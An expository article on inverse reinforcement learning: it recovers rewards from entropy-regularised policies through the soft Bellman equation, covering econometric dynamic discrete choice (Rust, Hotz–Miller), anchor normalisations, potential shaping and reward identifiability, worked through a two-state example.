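# Recovering rewards by inverting the soft Bellman equation from a learned policy

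## Regularised control and the soft Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent should act when each action earns an immediate reward and also changes the situation the agent faces next. Usually someone specifies the rewards, and an algorithm then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from the policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposes using it to learn a skill from an expert's example or to work out what a natural system is optimising. Economists also want to predict what people will do once the rules change, and knowing what people want is a better guide to this than a record of what they did under the old rules. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this use with Robert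 Lucas's critique of economic forecasting.

The inverse problem has a closed-form solution for agents that maximise either reward plus a bonus for random choices or reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference behaviour. The log-probability that such an agent takes an action is linear in the action's reward and future value, so one can solve for the reward given the probabilities and values. Econometricians were inverting choice probabilities this way by the late 1980s, and since 2023 researchers have applied the same relation to language models, treating them as policies that choose text.

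### States, actions and the ordinary optimum

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves it to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The agent's objective is the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

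A small example process has two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. In A, the reward is −0.22 for staying and −2.61 for going. In B, it is 0.49 for staying and 1.08 for going.

Richard Bellman observed in 1957 that an optimal plan consists of optimal sub-plans: whatever the first action was, the rest of the plan must be the best one from wherever that action led. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, set out the conditions under which this holds, and ordinary discounted reward satisfies them. The principle turns a search over whole futures into an equation about single steps. The best attainable value of a state is

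V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] },

where E averages over the possible next states. In the two-state process the solution is to stay in both states, which gives V(A) = −0.44 and V(B) = 0.98. Barring ties, the optimal policy puts probability one on a single action in each state.

### The entropy bonus and the KL penalty

A regularised agent has an extra term in its objective. In the simplest version, it maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + βH(π(·|s)), where H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of its choice of action. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and reaches log n when it is equally likely to take any of n actions. The temperature β sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual practical reason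 for the entropy term, which is that it keeps a learning agent exploring and stops it from settling too early on a mediocre action.

The more general version charges the agent for leaving a reference policy π_ref. The term in the objective becomes r(s,a) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that π_ref makes rare. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, work with this form because it contains the other. If π_ref is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals log n − H(π), so the penalty is the entropy bonus less a constant β log n at every step. The constant lowers every state's value by β log n/(1 − γ) and leaves the policy alone.

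Notation varies across this literature. Schulman and Nachum write the temperature as τ, while Cao writes it as λ. The letter β can stand for either the discount factor or the inverse temperature, so formulas from two papers can look alike but mean different things.

### Maximising at one state

Suppose the agent stands in state s and already knows Q(s,a), the total it can expect after each action, counting this step's reward and all later rewards and penalties. It has to pick a probability distribution p over actions that maximises

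Σ p(a)Q(s,a) − β Σ p(a) log( p(a) / π_ref(a|s) ).

Schulman and colleagues solve this without calculus. Define

Z(s) = Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) and π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s).

Taking logarithms of the second definition gives Q(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s). Put this into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel. What remains is

β log Z(s) − β KL(p‖π).

Only the second part depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best choice is p = π, and the value of the state is V(s) = β log Z(s).

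With an entropy bonus, the formulas no longer contain π_ref. The policy is the softmax of Q, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β), and the value is β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β), known as log-sum-exp. This is a smooth approximation to the maximum. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that, at temperature 1, log-sum-exp is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most log n, where n is the number of actions. At a general temperature, the upper limit on this gap becomes β log n. As Rosas and colleagues point out, the version weighted by π_ref approaches the average of Q under the reference policy when β is very large, and the ordinary maximum as β falls to zero.

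Nachum and colleagues reach the same optimum with Lagrange multipliers. They show that, at the optimum, Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action, including those the agent rarely takes. The inverse problem needs this property, which is much stronger than equality on average over the agent's choices. They also prove the converse, both for one state and for the whole process. If a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step equality at every state and action, then the policy is optimal and the value function is that policy's value function.

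### The soft Bellman equation and the log-ratio identity

So far Q was given. Linking it to the next state's value closes the loop and yields the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], with V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

The soft Bellman equation differs from Bellman's original only in replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp. Kang shows that, as with the original, applying the right-hand side to any two estimates of Q shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. For γ below 1, the equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting point.

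Now put the soft Bellman equation into the logarithm of the optimal policy:

**β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).**

With an entropy bonus, the left side is β log π(a|s). An observer who knows β and the reference could in principle measure the left side. The right side combines the reward with the values of two states. Both sides equal the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the agent's overall prospects in that state.

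*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives a second interpretation of the same quantity. It treats the regularised agent as playing a game against an imagined opponent who can change the rewards but is penalised for doing so. Against the optimal policy, the opponent does best by subtracting each action's soft advantage from its reward. All the actions in a state then have the same value, so the agent can't gain by changing their probabilities.

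The logarithm in the identity comes from the choice of penalty. Other convex penalties have their own soft Bellman equations, and Brekelmans and colleagues treat one family of them, the α-divergences. Some of these penalties lead to optimal policies that give certain actions zero probability, and the log-ratio formula fails for those agents. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an axiomatic reason, beyond convenience, to prefer the KL or entropy form. If the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values, regardless of which other actions are available, and better actions are likelier, then with three or more actions the policy must have the exponential form. A further axiom ties an action's probability to the value the agent would lose if that action were removed, and it forces the bonus to be the entropy times a constant. On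 this reading, the bonus is the value of being able to choose rather than having the action drawn from an imposed lottery with the same odds.

Pitis describes the last axiom as a strong assumption and says that the first fails when actions are near-duplicates. The argument is also about how to design an agent, so it gives little reason to think that an agent we didn't design, such as an expert driver, follows the softmax rule. The inversion requires that the agent does follow it.

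### Why an unregularised policy reveals less

Without any bonus, the two-state agent always stays in whichever state it is in. If the staying rewards are held fixed, any reward below −0.93 for going from A produces the same behaviour, so an observer cannot distinguish −2.61 from −1 or minus a million. The reward for going from B could be anything under 1.20. Multiplying all four rewards by ten doesn't change the behaviour either. Cao and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits whatever the agent does.

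Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the general position exactly. Take a policy that uses every optimal action in each state. A reward is compatible with it if and only if some function Ψ of the state, playing the part of a value function, satisfies

r(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the best actions and strict inequality for all the others. The observer learns that each inferior action falls short. The size of the shortfall can be any positive number, chosen separately for each action in each state.

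With an entropy bonus, by contrast, the agent's Bellman identity rearranges to r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] = V(s) + β log π(a|s). The value of each action therefore falls short of V(s) by −β log π(a|s), which an observer can work out from the agent's behaviour. Since the softmax gives every action a positive probability, a long enough record shows them all. Cao and colleagues need only counts of how often the agent took each action in each state, provided it can get from any state to any other. How often the regularised agent takes a worse action shows how much worse that action is. For example, an action it takes one time in a hundred is worse by β log 50 than one it takes half the time in the same state.

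The gain depends on knowing the temperature β. Doubling all the rewards and β together leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone determines the rewards only in units of β. Even when β is known, more than one reward function is consistent with the policy.

### The two-state process solved forwards

With β = 1 and an entropy bonus, we can solve the soft Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly, starting from V(A) = V(B) = 0. The first round gives V(A) = −0.13 and V(B) = 1.52, the second gives −0.10 and 1.83, and the third gives −0.05 and 1.93. Because γ = 0.5, each round at least halves the largest error, and the values converge to V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 2.

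| State and action | Immediate reward | Discounted value of next state | Q | exp(Q) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| A, go | −2.61 | 1 | −1.61 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| B, stay | 0.49 | 1 | 1.49 | 4.44 | 0.6 |
| B, go | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 | 2.94 | 0.4 |

The solution is easy to check. In A the exponentials add up to 1, whose logarithm is 0. In B they add up to 7.38, whose logarithm is 2. Dividing each exponential by its state's total gives the policy.

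In state B, the reward for going is more than twice the reward for staying, yet the agent stays with probability 0.6. If it ignored the future, it would go with probability 0.64. It stays more often because staying keeps it in a state with value 2, which discounting reduces to 1, while going takes it to a state with value 0. Subtracting the identity for going from the identity for staying gives log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which is the sum of a reward difference of −0.59 and a discounted future value difference of +1. Assuming that the more likely action has the higher reward would therefore give the reward difference the wrong sign.

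A soft value is also larger than the reward the agent can expect to collect. From B, this policy earns an expected discounted reward of about 0.74, less than the 0.98 that an agent who always stayed would earn. The remaining 1.26 of V(B) is entropy bonus. We can also use this example to check Pitis's reading of the bonus as the worth of a choice. Removing "go" from B, while holding the values of the next states fixed, lowers V(B) from 2 to 1.49. The loss is 0.51, and 1 − exp(−0.51) is 0.4, the probability of going.

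Recovering the rewards also depends on how the agent plans. Skalse and colleagues distinguish this agent from a "Boltzmann-rational" one, which computes the unregularised action-values and then applies a softmax to them. With the same rewards and temperature, the Boltzmann-rational agent would stay with probability 0.84 in A and 0.53 in B. The two agents behave similarly, but applying the log-ratio identity to the second agent's probabilities could not recover the true rewards.

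How much of the reward column could an observer fill in after seeing only the last column of the table? The observer knows how the actions move the agent between A and B, knows that γ is 0.5 and β is 1, and assumes that the agent is optimal for its entropy-regularised objective. The identity gives one equation for each of the four probabilities, and these equations contain six unknowns, the four rewards and the two state values.

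## The first inversions, in economics and control (1987–2010)

An observer of the two-state agent has four equations and six unknowns, so they need two more constraints. Econometricians usually get these by assuming the reward of one action in each state. Their models don't look like entropy regularisation at first, because the agent gets no bonus for randomness and always takes the action it likes best. Its choices look random only because the observer can't see everything the agent sees.

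### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to replace the engine or keep it, with running costs that rose with mileage. Rust aimed to infer the costs behind these decisions, including those not recorded in any ledger, such as the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. He had records for 162 buses through May 1985 and estimated his model on 104 of them.

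If only mileage mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same threshold mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. A common remedy was to add a random error to the predicted choice, but Rust thought it inconsistent to assume that the agent optimises and then let him depart from the optimum at random. Rust instead modelled the randomness as a monthly shock to each option, an extra gain or cost that Zurcher sees and the statistician doesn't. For example, a component might fail, which makes keeping the engine less attractive, or the workshop might have no free bays, which makes replacing it less attractive. Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice.

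### Why private shocks give the same policy as an entropy bonus

Rust assumed that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution. With mean zero and spread β, the probability that a shock is below x is

exp( −exp( −x/β − 0.577 ) ),

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is that action's shock. The largest total is below x only if every total is below x, so one multiplies the separate probabilities. Multiplying them adds up the inner exponentials, and the result is

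exp( −exp( −x/β − 0.577 ) × Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β) ).

The value of the best option follows another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, and its mean is β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β), the log-sum-exp of the Q-values. A similar calculation shows that the probability of each action being the best is the softmax of the Q-values. The value, the policy and hence the soft Bellman equation are the same as those of the entropy-regularised agent, except that β now measures the spread of the shocks.

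Kang proves the equivalence in full, which means that no record of states and actions, however long, could be used to distinguish the two agents. Kang also shows that the shocks account for the entropy bonus. When the agent chooses action a, the average shock to that action is −β log π(a|s). The agent can choose a good action without a favourable shock, but it chooses a poor one only when its shock is unusually favourable. In state B of the two-state process, the average shock is 0.51 when the agent stays and 0.92 when it goes. Weighted by the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, these average 0.67, which is the entropy of the choice. By seeing the shocks before choosing, the agent gains on average exactly what the other agent receives as an entropy bonus.

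The equivalence requires new, independent shocks each period. Rust tested this by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's once mileage was known. He found no strong evidence that it did for the 1975 buses, but the test rejected the assumption for the newer buses and for all 104 together. Rust suspected lasting differences between buses that the model left out. If such differences exist, the observed frequencies combine several policies, while the formula is meant for only one.

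### What the bus data could not settle

Rust recovered the costs by repeatedly solving the forward problem. For each guess at the cost parameters, his algorithm solved the soft Bellman equation, compared the predicted choices with Zurcher's, and adjusted the guess. Each comparison on the full data took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

The estimates were in units of β, so Rust needed a price from outside the model to convert them into dollars. Replacing an engine on the newer buses cost $9,499 on average, and the estimated cost was 11.73 units, which makes β about $810. On this scale, Zurcher behaved as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on a newer bus and by $1.70 on a 1975 bus. This would explain why he replaced the newer engines sooner even though they cost more to replace.

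The discount factor γ was harder to estimate. With costs assumed to rise linearly with mileage, a far-sighted Zurcher (γ = 0.9999) fitted the data better than one who ignored the future (γ = 0), with log-likelihoods of −300.25 and −306.64. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, corrected some of the data processing and got essentially the same p-values for the tests of short-sightedness. But the evidence of foresight depended on the assumption of linear costs, because both values of γ gave −261.64 when Rust allowed the cost to be any function of mileage.

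The far-sighted and short-sighted models forecast the same demand for engines at the parts cost the company actually paid, $4,343, but in the short-sighted model demand responds much more strongly to price changes. Engine prices had hardly varied, so it was impossible to tell from the company's records alone which model's forecasts were right at other prices.

### From probabilities to value differences

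*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, by Hotz and Miller (1993), removed the need to solve the forward problem at every guess. Its central result is that, for a known distribution of shocks, the probabilities of the actions in a state determine the differences between their values. With Gumbel shocks the inverse has a simple form:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = β log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ).

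As with the entropy-regularised agent, counts of people's choices are enough to estimate the right side.

Hotz and Miller illustrate the method with a couple deciding each period whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is permanent and leaves no further choices, so its value is easy to write down. The value of waiting is harder, because it includes all the decisions the couple might make later. The identity V(s) = Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) holds for every action, including sterilisation, so the value of arriving at next year with a given family is the value of being sterilised then, minus β times the log of the share of such couples who choose it. When nearly all of them choose it, the log is close to zero and having the choice adds little, but it adds more as the share falls.

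They then estimated a larger model on white married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey, who could use no contraception, temporary contraception or sterilisation. There were so many possible family histories that solving this model repeatedly, as Rust had done with the buses, would have taken too much computation. The shortcut requires the survey to cover the situations that couples might reach later, and the method as they set it out doesn't allow for lasting characteristics that affect the choice but that the survey didn't record. For many histories, the survey also has few or no couples, so the estimates have to use data from couples with similar histories.

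### The anchor action

Value differences within a state are not enough to recover rewards. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what else an observer must know. Their proof covers two periods and any known distribution of shocks. If the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the current reward and future value of one reference action are fixed, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the observed choices. Any other values of these quantities give another set of rewards that fits equally well. Knowing that the process ends on a certain date, or that one action is final, doesn't remove the ambiguity. An extra assumption can identify the discount factor, for instance that some variable affects what happens next but not a particular measure of current value.

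Kang gives the argument for an endless process. Let a₀ be the anchor action, whose reward is known to be zero in every state.

1. The policy gives the value differences, by the Hotz–Miller formula. Every Q(s,a) is then known once Q(s,a₀) is.

2. At the anchor action, the soft Bellman equation has no unknown reward in it. Combined with V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − β log π(a₀|s), it becomes

   V(s) = γE[V(s') | s, a₀] − β log π(a₀|s).

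   This is a linear equation in V, with no log-sum-exp and no reward. For γ below 1 it has exactly one solution.

3. With V known, the reward of every action follows from the soft Bellman equation:

   r(s,a) = V(s) + β log π(a|s) − γE[V(s') | s, a].

The middle step is the ordinary equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with −β log π(a₀|s) in place of the reward.

For the two-state agent, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, we anchor the reward for "stay" at zero. Staying in A leads back to A, so V(A) = 0.5V(A) − log 0.8, which gives V(A) = 0.45. Likewise, V(B) = 0.5V(B) − log 0.6 gives V(B) = 1.02. The reward for going from A is then 0.45 + log 0.2 − 0.51 = −1.67, and the reward for going from B is 1.02 + log 0.4 − 0.22 = −0.12. The table compares these numbers with the true ones and with those obtained by anchoring "go" instead.

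| | True reward | "Stay" set to 0 | "Go" set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.22 | 0 | 1.16 |
| A, go | −2.61 | −1.67 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0.49 | 0 | 0.64 |
| B, go | 1.08 | −0.12 | 0 |
| V(A) | 0 | 0.45 | 2.76 |
| V(B) | 2 | 1.02 | 2.29 |

All three columns of rewards produce the same policy, but the agent is maximising only one of them. At B, the true reward for going is 0.59 higher than the reward for staying. With "stay" anchored, the inferred reward for going is 0.12 lower than the reward for staying, and with "go" anchored it is 0.64 lower, so an observer using either anchor would think that the agent dislikes leaving B.

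The error comes from assuming that the anchor action, staying, has the same reward in both states. Its true reward is −0.22 in A and 0.49 in B, which is one reason B is the better state. Setting both rewards to zero removes that advantage, so the other rewards have to change to keep the policy the same. The true value of B exceeds the recovered value by 0.98, the total discounted reward for staying there forever.

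### Is the anchor a harmless normalisation?

Kang correctly calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because some reward with a zero at the anchor will fit whatever the agent does. For the same reason, data on the agent's choices could never show the anchor to be wrong.

The word "normalisation" comes from models of a single choice. If someone picks once between tea and coffee, only the difference in utility affects the pick, so one can set the utility of tea to zero without loss of generality. In a dynamic model the agent's actions also influence which state comes next, so setting an action's utility to zero in every state is a substantive assumption that the action has the same utility in all of them. Magnac and Thesmar likewise point out that one can recover the differences between utilities from the data in the static case but not in the dynamic case.

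Rust estimated the cost of engine replacement in the bus study, although Kang describes replacement as an anchor whose cost was known in advance. Rust did assume that this cost was the same at every mileage, and he set the running cost of a new engine to zero. A mechanic might well accept these assumptions, but the replacement records can't confirm them, so the analyst has to defend them from knowledge of buses. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) similarly suggest, in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, that an outside option might reasonably have zero reward.

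Economists often care less about the rewards than about what people would do under a new policy. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Scott, Souza-Rodrigues and Kalouptsidi, 2016) showed that such predictions can be right even when the rewards are wrong, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for this. The two-state agent provides an example where wrong rewards still give the right prediction and another where they don't.

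Suppose the reward for choosing "go" in B increases by 1. Adding 1 to the true reward and solving the soft Bellman equation raises the probability of "go" from 0.40 to 0.58. Adding 1 to the reward recovered with "stay" anchored also gives 0.58, even though that reward is wrong.

Suppose instead that "go" stops working and leaves the agent where it is. Both actions lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards matter. The real agent would choose "go" in B with probability 0.64, but the anchored reward predicts 0.47. The columns of the table differ by a function of the current state minus the discounted value of that function at the next state. Adding a reward for going doesn't change how the agent moves between states, so this difference still has no effect on behaviour. When "go" leads to a different state than before, the difference no longer cancels because it was built from the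 old movements.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, extended the analysis to a broad class of changes, including changes to the choices people have. In both a model of firms entering and leaving a market and a model of how farmers use their land, they found that the data determine some predictions but not others. Undetermined predictions seem to be more common. According to Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, the data determine a single answer for only a narrow set of counterfactuals. For the rest, they ask how far the data can narrow the range of answers.

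So the anchor is harmless for fitting behaviour and for some forecasts, but it can mislead anyone who reads the recovered rewards as what the agent wants, or who uses them to predict its behaviour in an environment with different dynamics.

### Costs read against passive dynamics

Control engineers reached an inversion using a formulation with an explicit reference policy. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, consider a system with passive dynamics, which describe how it moves when nobody controls it, as when a pendulum swings under gravity and is jostled by noise. The controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly, and is penalized for the state it is in and for the KL divergence between its own dynamics and the passive ones. The passive dynamics are an early form of π_ref, defined over next states instead of actions.

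Write r(s) for minus the cost of being in state s. For a task that ends when the system reaches a goal, with no discounting and β = 1, the optimal controller satisfies

log( π(s'|s) / π_ref(s'|s) ) = r(s) + V(s') − V(s).

This is the log-ratio identity again, except that the reward depends only on the current state. Because r(s) is the same whichever state comes next, subtracting the equations for two possible next states removes both r(s) and V(s), and leaves the difference in value between the two destinations. If enough destinations overlap, these differences connect all the states, and the known value of the goal fixes the level. The rewards then follow from the equation above. Dvijotham and Todorov conclude that in this class of problems the policy determines both the cost and the value function, with no need for an anchor. The passive dynamics do have to leave some choice, because where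 only one next state is possible, the controller can't depart from π_ref and its behaviour reveals nothing.

Their algorithm, OptV, finds the value function that makes the observed moves most likely, then computes the costs from it by formula. The search is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck at a poor local solution, and like the Hotz–Miller method it never solves the forward problem. Searching over costs directly is much slower, because each step requires solving the forward problem. They show that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, amounts to this slower search with uniform passive dynamics. Until then it had been unclear which control problem that method was inverting.

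On a simulated inverted pendulum, OptV recovered the optimal policy almost exactly, with an average cost of 13.06. Two earlier methods found policies with costs of 41.15 and 57.21. The test favoured OptV because the demonstrator was the kind of controller OptV assumes and the algorithm was given the true transition probabilities. A fairer test used a grid of squares with obstacles and an ordinary reward-maximising agent. The recovered policy's cost was 6% higher than the best policy's on the smallest grid and 0.3% higher on the largest, and the recovered value function was very similar to the true one. Results this close are not guaranteed. In a second pendulum task with only 12,000 observed moves, the basic version of OptV did quite poorly, and the method needed a smoother representation of the value function.

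Behaviour can contradict the assumption of a state-only reward, unlike the choice of an anchor. In the discounted version of this model with uniform passive dynamics, the odds of moving to B rather than A depend only on the values of A and B, so they must be the same wherever the agent starts. The two-state agent's odds are 1 to 4 from A and 3 to 2 from B, and no state-only reward can produce both. This conclusion depends on the passive dynamics being uniform. If they instead matched the agent's own probabilities, the log-ratio would be zero everywhere, and a reward of zero in both states would explain the behaviour.

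## Which rewards fit a given policy (1999–2021)

The rewards recovered by anchoring "stay" and by anchoring "go" differed only by a function of the current state minus the discounted value of the same function at the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied changes of this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to help agents learn faster.

### Potential shaping

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, because most of what it tries earns nothing. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping, but these can lead to behavior the designer didn't want. For example, the two-state agent without its entropy bonus always stays where it is. If a designer who wants it in B adds 3 to the reward for each move from A to B, the agent's best plan is to move back and forth between the two states forever,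 collecting the extra reward on every second step.

Potential shaping avoids this problem. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward. (Ng and colleagues use the opposite sign, which only swaps Φ for −Φ.) Along any path the additions sum to

Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. To add a reward of 3 for moving from A to B, the designer could set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −6. Each step spent staying in B then adds −3, and leaving B adds −6. The extra rewards for an agent starting in A have a discounted total of zero, whatever it does.

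The cancellation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can lead to a policy that is suboptimal under the original reward in some environment. In a single known environment, many more changes preserve an unregularised agent's optimal policy, since inferior actions can be worse than the best one by any amount.

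Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its initial Q estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess about how good each state is.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to agents with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Shaping leaves these terms unchanged because they depend on the policy, not the reward. It adds the same Φ(s₀) to every policy's total, so the optimal policy does not change. The soft value of each state s rises by Φ(s).

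### One reward for every value function

Shaping turns one reward that fits a policy into many others. Cao and colleagues proved that, for an entropy-regularised agent in a known environment, it produces all of them. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. With γ below 1 and β known, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and gives the states the soft values v:

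**r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].**

Only one reward can fit a given policy π and value function v, because the log-ratio identity fixes it. To check that this reward works, we can substitute it into the soft Bellman equation with v as the value function. The γE[v(s')] terms cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of these Q-values over actions is v(s) + β log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1.

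It remains to rule out a second solution V. Cao and colleagues define g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/β and reduce the soft Bellman equation to

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

In the state where g is largest, the right side is at most exp(γ max g). So max g is no greater than γ max g, and since γ is below 1, max g can't be positive. By the same reasoning in the state where g is smallest, min g can't be negative. Hence g is zero everywhere and V equals v.

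If two rewards fit the same policy, subtracting their formulas cancels the log-probabilities and leaves a potential-shaping term whose potential Φ is the difference between the two value functions.

A process with n states and k actions has nk rewards. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined, and an anchor action fixes it by adding one assumption per state.

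More rewards fit a given policy if the reward can also depend on the next state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) allow in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the agent might receive 1 in one state and −1 in the other, or 0 in both. It behaves the same way under either reward because its behaviour depends only on the average, but the averages differ once the odds change. Adamczyk and colleagues' claim that only potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged is true of the reward averaged over next states.

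The policy doesn't determine the discount factor either. The theorem holds for every γ below 1, so the same behaviour is optimal for a patient agent with one reward and an impatient agent with another. This is why Rust's bus data couldn't show whether Zurcher was far-sighted once running costs could take any form.

### The log-probability reward

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward β log π(a|s). For the two-state agent, this gives −0.22 for staying in A, −1.61 for leaving A, −0.51 for staying in B and −0.92 for leaving B. In each state the expected reward is minus the entropy of the choice, so the entropy bonus cancels it exactly. Every state therefore has the same value, and the agent would behave the same way if it ignored the future.

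Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make this choice. These methods assume that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the environment's transition probabilities. The true probability is the product of the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Matching the two expressions step by step gives π(a|s) proportional to exp(r(s,a)/β), which is correct only if all states have the same value. Cao and colleagues therefore say that these methods treat the demonstrator as myopic.

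An appendix to the paper qualifies this criticism. In a deterministic process with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, a far-sighted agent's trajectories do follow the exponential formula. The formula breaks down in random environments. The paper shows that, even if the rewards in the formula can vary over time, the best fit to the agent's behaviour is its soft advantage, up to a constant for each time step. The soft advantage equals the reward only if the value is the same in every state.

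*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to the formula. The environment picks the next state uniformly at random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent can't affect how often it visits that state, so it maximises entropy by choosing actions uniformly. According to the formula, replacing an ordinary state in a trajectory with the high-reward one would make the trajectory about 22,000 times more likely, but no policy could produce that difference. The reward in this example also can't be inferred from behaviour at all, because an agent with the same reward in every state would act identically.

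### The locked door

Think of A and B as two rooms with a door between them. As long as the door works, every choice of v predicts the same behaviour. Now suppose that someone locks B from the outside, so that "go" no longer works there and only the immediate rewards matter. The theorem gives the difference between the two rewards in B as

r(B,go) − r(B,stay) = log(0.4/0.6) + 0.5[v(B) − v(A)].

| Reward | v(B) − v(A) | r(B,go) − r(B,stay) | Probability of "go" in the locked room |
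|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Log-probability | 0 | −0.41 | 0.40 |
| "Stay" anchored at 0 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| "Go" anchored at 0 | −0.46 | −0.64 | 0.35 |

The agent's true reward is higher for going than for staying. While the door worked, the agent was reluctant to go because going would take it out of the better room. The log-probability reward encodes all of this reluctance as a lower immediate reward for going, so it predicts that the agent will be just as reluctant when going no longer takes it out of the room. Anchoring "stay" attributes part of the reluctance to lost future reward, but too little.

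The table understates the problem, because v(A) and v(B) can take any values. The predicted probability is 0.99 if v(B) exceeds v(A) by 10, and 0.01 if v(A) exceeds v(B) by 8.4. So even a complete record of the agent's behaviour with the door open is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1 after someone locks the door.

Skalse and Abate find the same ambiguity for all the common models of behaviour, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents. The ambiguity is harmless if the recovered reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one.

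### Two discount factors or two environments

The agent's choices after the door is locked can also help recover the rewards. Suppose the agent now chooses "go" in B with probability 0.64. The log-odds are 0.59, so the equation above gives v(B) − v(A) = 2. The theorem then yields all four rewards up to a constant. The agent's choices can't determine that constant, because adding c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and changes no choice.

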